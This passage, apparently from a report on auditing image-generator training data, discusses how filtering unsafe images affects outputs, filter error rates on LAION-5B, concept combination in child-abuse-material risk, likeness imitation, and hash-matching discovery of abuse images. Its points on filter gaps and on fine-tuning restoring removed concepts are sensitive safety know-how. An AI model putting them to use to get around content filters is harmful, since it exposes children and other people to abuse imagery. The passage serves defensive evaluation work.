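| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 23.8% | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 29.0% | 1.5% | 26.2% |

Removing the unsafe images from the original data left about four-fifths of the unsafe outputs. The size of the effect depends heavily on the prompts. If only one prompt in 100 had asked for unsafe content, the same improvement on those prompts would have lowered the overall rate of unsafe outputs by less than 0.05 points. On ordinary prompts, the differences between models were no larger than chance would explain.

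The effect also depends on the rest of the training data. The same 96,000 unsafe images gave a rate of 20.6% in the full set but 26.2% in a set of one million. Keeping the unsafe share at 1.2% gave similar rates at both sizes, so an auditor who trains on a smaller sample to save money should preserve the proportions. Preserving them worked less well with only 100,000 images, where the rate rose to 23.5%.

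Pictures of weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but outputs of that kind accounted for only 0.8 points of the difference. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Friedrich and colleagues removed all the unsafe images together, so these figures do not show what removing either category alone would do. Pictures of weapons, for example, might also have contributed to violent outputs.

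The filter did not measurably reduce image quality. For the model trained without the unsafe images, the measured rate of unsafe outputs ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across four classifiers. But with all four, the rate rose as the unsafe share of the training data increased from 0% to 1.2% and then 5%.

### What a 99% accurate filter leaves behind

The remaining unsafe outputs may be due to images that the filter missed. The public dataset LAION-5B contains links to 5.8 billion images. LAION (2024), the non-profit that compiled it, removed about 176 million of them from a later version as probably sexual or otherwise unsafe. If all of these are unsafe, a filter that correctly classifies 99% of unsafe images and 99% of harmless ones would miss about 1.8 million unsafe images and wrongly remove about 56 million harmless ones.

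| | Unsafe images | Harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 176 million | 5.62 billion |
| Removed | 174 million | 56 million |
| Left in the data | 1.76 million | 5.57 billion |

Almost a quarter of the removed images are harmless, and 1.76 million unsafe ones stay in the dataset. For a category that makes up one image in a million, the filter would miss only 58 of 5,800 images, but it would flag 58 million harmless images along with the other 5,742. A filter that removed nothing would be 97% accurate in the first case and 99.9999% accurate in the second, so an auditor needs separate rates for misses and false alarms.

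The missed images may add little to the overall rate of unsafe outputs. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to their results, where $u$ is the unsafe percentage of the training data:

$$q(u)=16.6+10.6\,\frac{u^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+u^{1.16}}$$

In this example, filtering lowers $u$ from 3% to 0.03%, and the curve predicts that unsafe outputs fall from about 24.5% to 16.8%. That is only 0.2 points above the rate with no unsafe training images. The curve is a rough guide because it misses some measured rates by more than a point and comes from much smaller datasets. Even if the prediction holds, 1.76 million images could be plenty for learning a narrower subject.

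Friedrich and colleagues also tested a stricter filter that removed every image flagged by any of four classifiers. It discarded another 14.7% of the images but lowered the rate only from 16.6% to 13.6%. A majority of the three additional classifiers flagged just 1% of the images that passed the first filter, so missed images probably explain little of the remaining rate.

### Harmless images, harmful combinations

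A generator can also combine things it has learned separately. Suppose it can draw a penguin in a top hat after training either on pictures of penguins in top hats or on separate pictures of penguins and of top hats. If its training data include both kinds, removing the pictures of penguins in top hats changes nothing, because the separate pictures are enough. Removing every picture of a penguin, or every picture of a top hat, stops it from drawing the combination. The retraining test would then identify ordinary penguin pictures as a cause, even though they are harmless.

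Friedrich and colleagues think such combinations explain much of the remaining rate. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not test it by removing the harmless ingredients. Some of the rate also depends on the text encoder, which turns prompts into vectors and was trained on data that the image filter did not cover. The filtered model made unsafe pictures 14.7% of the time with CLIP as the encoder, and 9.6% of the time with a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe meanings.

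Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that a generator's ability to combine concepts matters particularly for this material. The US legal definition requires both a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, and a generator might learn about each from separate, lawful images. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. A case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) lists both abuse images and the mixture of explicit adult images with harmless pictures of minors as risk factors in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but does not separate their effects.

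Creţu and colleagues tested this kind of filtering with a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. They trained generators from scratch on two collections, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images, with and without a filter to remove pictures of children. Within each collection, the filtered and unfiltered models started from the same parameters. The filter was the best of more than 20 detection methods tested on a sample from the smaller collection. In that sample, it found 93.9% of the pictures of children but also flagged 35% of those showing only adults. On the larger collection, it found 87.3% of the pictures of children. They estimated that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller collection after filtering, and at least 519,000 in the larger.

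Human raters were much less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses. But 12 attempts with the smaller filtered model, or nine with the larger, were enough for a 95% chance of getting such a picture, which implies success rates of roughly 22% and 28% per attempt. The unfiltered models needed only a few attempts fewer. The children in the filtered models' pictures looked seven to eight years older.

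Filtering also affected other subjects. Both filtered models drew older women when asked for a "mother". The larger one was also worse at drawing playgrounds, and more of its pictures of women looked like paintings. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others. A standard measure of overall image quality showed few significant changes, so an auditor relying on it would have missed most of these side effects.

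A broader filter can work better. Creţu and colleagues cite a generator trained without pictures of people, whose developers could not get it to draw any. To simulate perfect filtering, they also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a cartoon character created after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character, but the model could draw it after further training. They conclude that filtering offers limited protection when users can only send prompts, and none when users can change the model's parameters.

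Further training can raise the rate of unsafe outputs even when the new images are safe. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their filtered model on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of which their four classifiers flagged as unsafe, its rate of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. If someone has modified a generator, removing images from its original training data may not explain what it produces now.

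### A real person's likeness

For unwanted pictures of a real person, the natural set of training data to test is every image of that person. Verma and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion needs between 234 and 527 images to imitate a face, depending on the version and on whether the person is a celebrity or a politician. Finding the threshold by retraining would have cost an estimated $10 million for one person who appears in 100,000 images.

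Grouping training images by name can miss some pictures of a person. The dataset had 172 images of the actor Thandiwe Newton under that name, well below the threshold, yet the model imitated Newton much better than other celebrities with similar counts. Another 12,177 images used the spelling "Thandie". An auditor who removed only the first 172 would probably see no change and could wrongly conclude that the generator could imitate Newton without pictures of the actor.

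### Finding illegal files in LAION-5B

Searching a dataset for illegal files is a different task from finding the data responsible for an output. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B, parts of which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel mainly used hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprints of files with those of known abuse images. Thiel also used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates, which outside organisations then checked. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the search found 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of which were externally confirmed. LAION withdrew the dataset.

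In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset. To make it, LAION compared the dataset with Thiel's list and more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations, then removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the number covers only material that those organisations knew about by July 2024.

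Retraining could not have found these files, because an auditor has to identify images before removing them. It probably would not detect their combined effect either, as they made up about one in 2.6 million of the links. Scanning can find a file, but it does not show that the file influenced a generator. It may not even show that a developer used the file. Stability AI said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

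Scanning also works on a large scale. Amazon told US Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that in 2025 it detected 1,098,047 possible instances of abuse material, removed them before training its models and reported them to the authorities' clearing house for such material. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that Amazon's reports came from matches with known images and that none involved AI-generated material. Fingerprints cannot identify abuse images that nobody has catalogued.

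### Comparisons that the law rules out

Most US institutions, including Thiel's team, cannot legally view abuse material to verify it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Hash matching lets them search for it without viewing it. Retraining has no similar legal workaround, because one of the two models has to be trained on the illegal images. Friedrich and colleagues say they could not legally train or test on such content, and Creţu and colleagues used a substitute for the same reason.

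Even if an auditor had a model already trained on illegal images, measuring the effect of removing them would mean getting both that model and one trained without them to attempt illegal pictures, then counting the successes. Creţu and colleagues warn that a substitute may behave differently, and theirs covered only pictures with visible faces. Experiments with substitutes can show that a filter is weak, but they cannot establish how much particular abuse images contributed to a generator's illegal outputs. Developers do not need that evidence to justify deleting the images, because possessing them is illegal.
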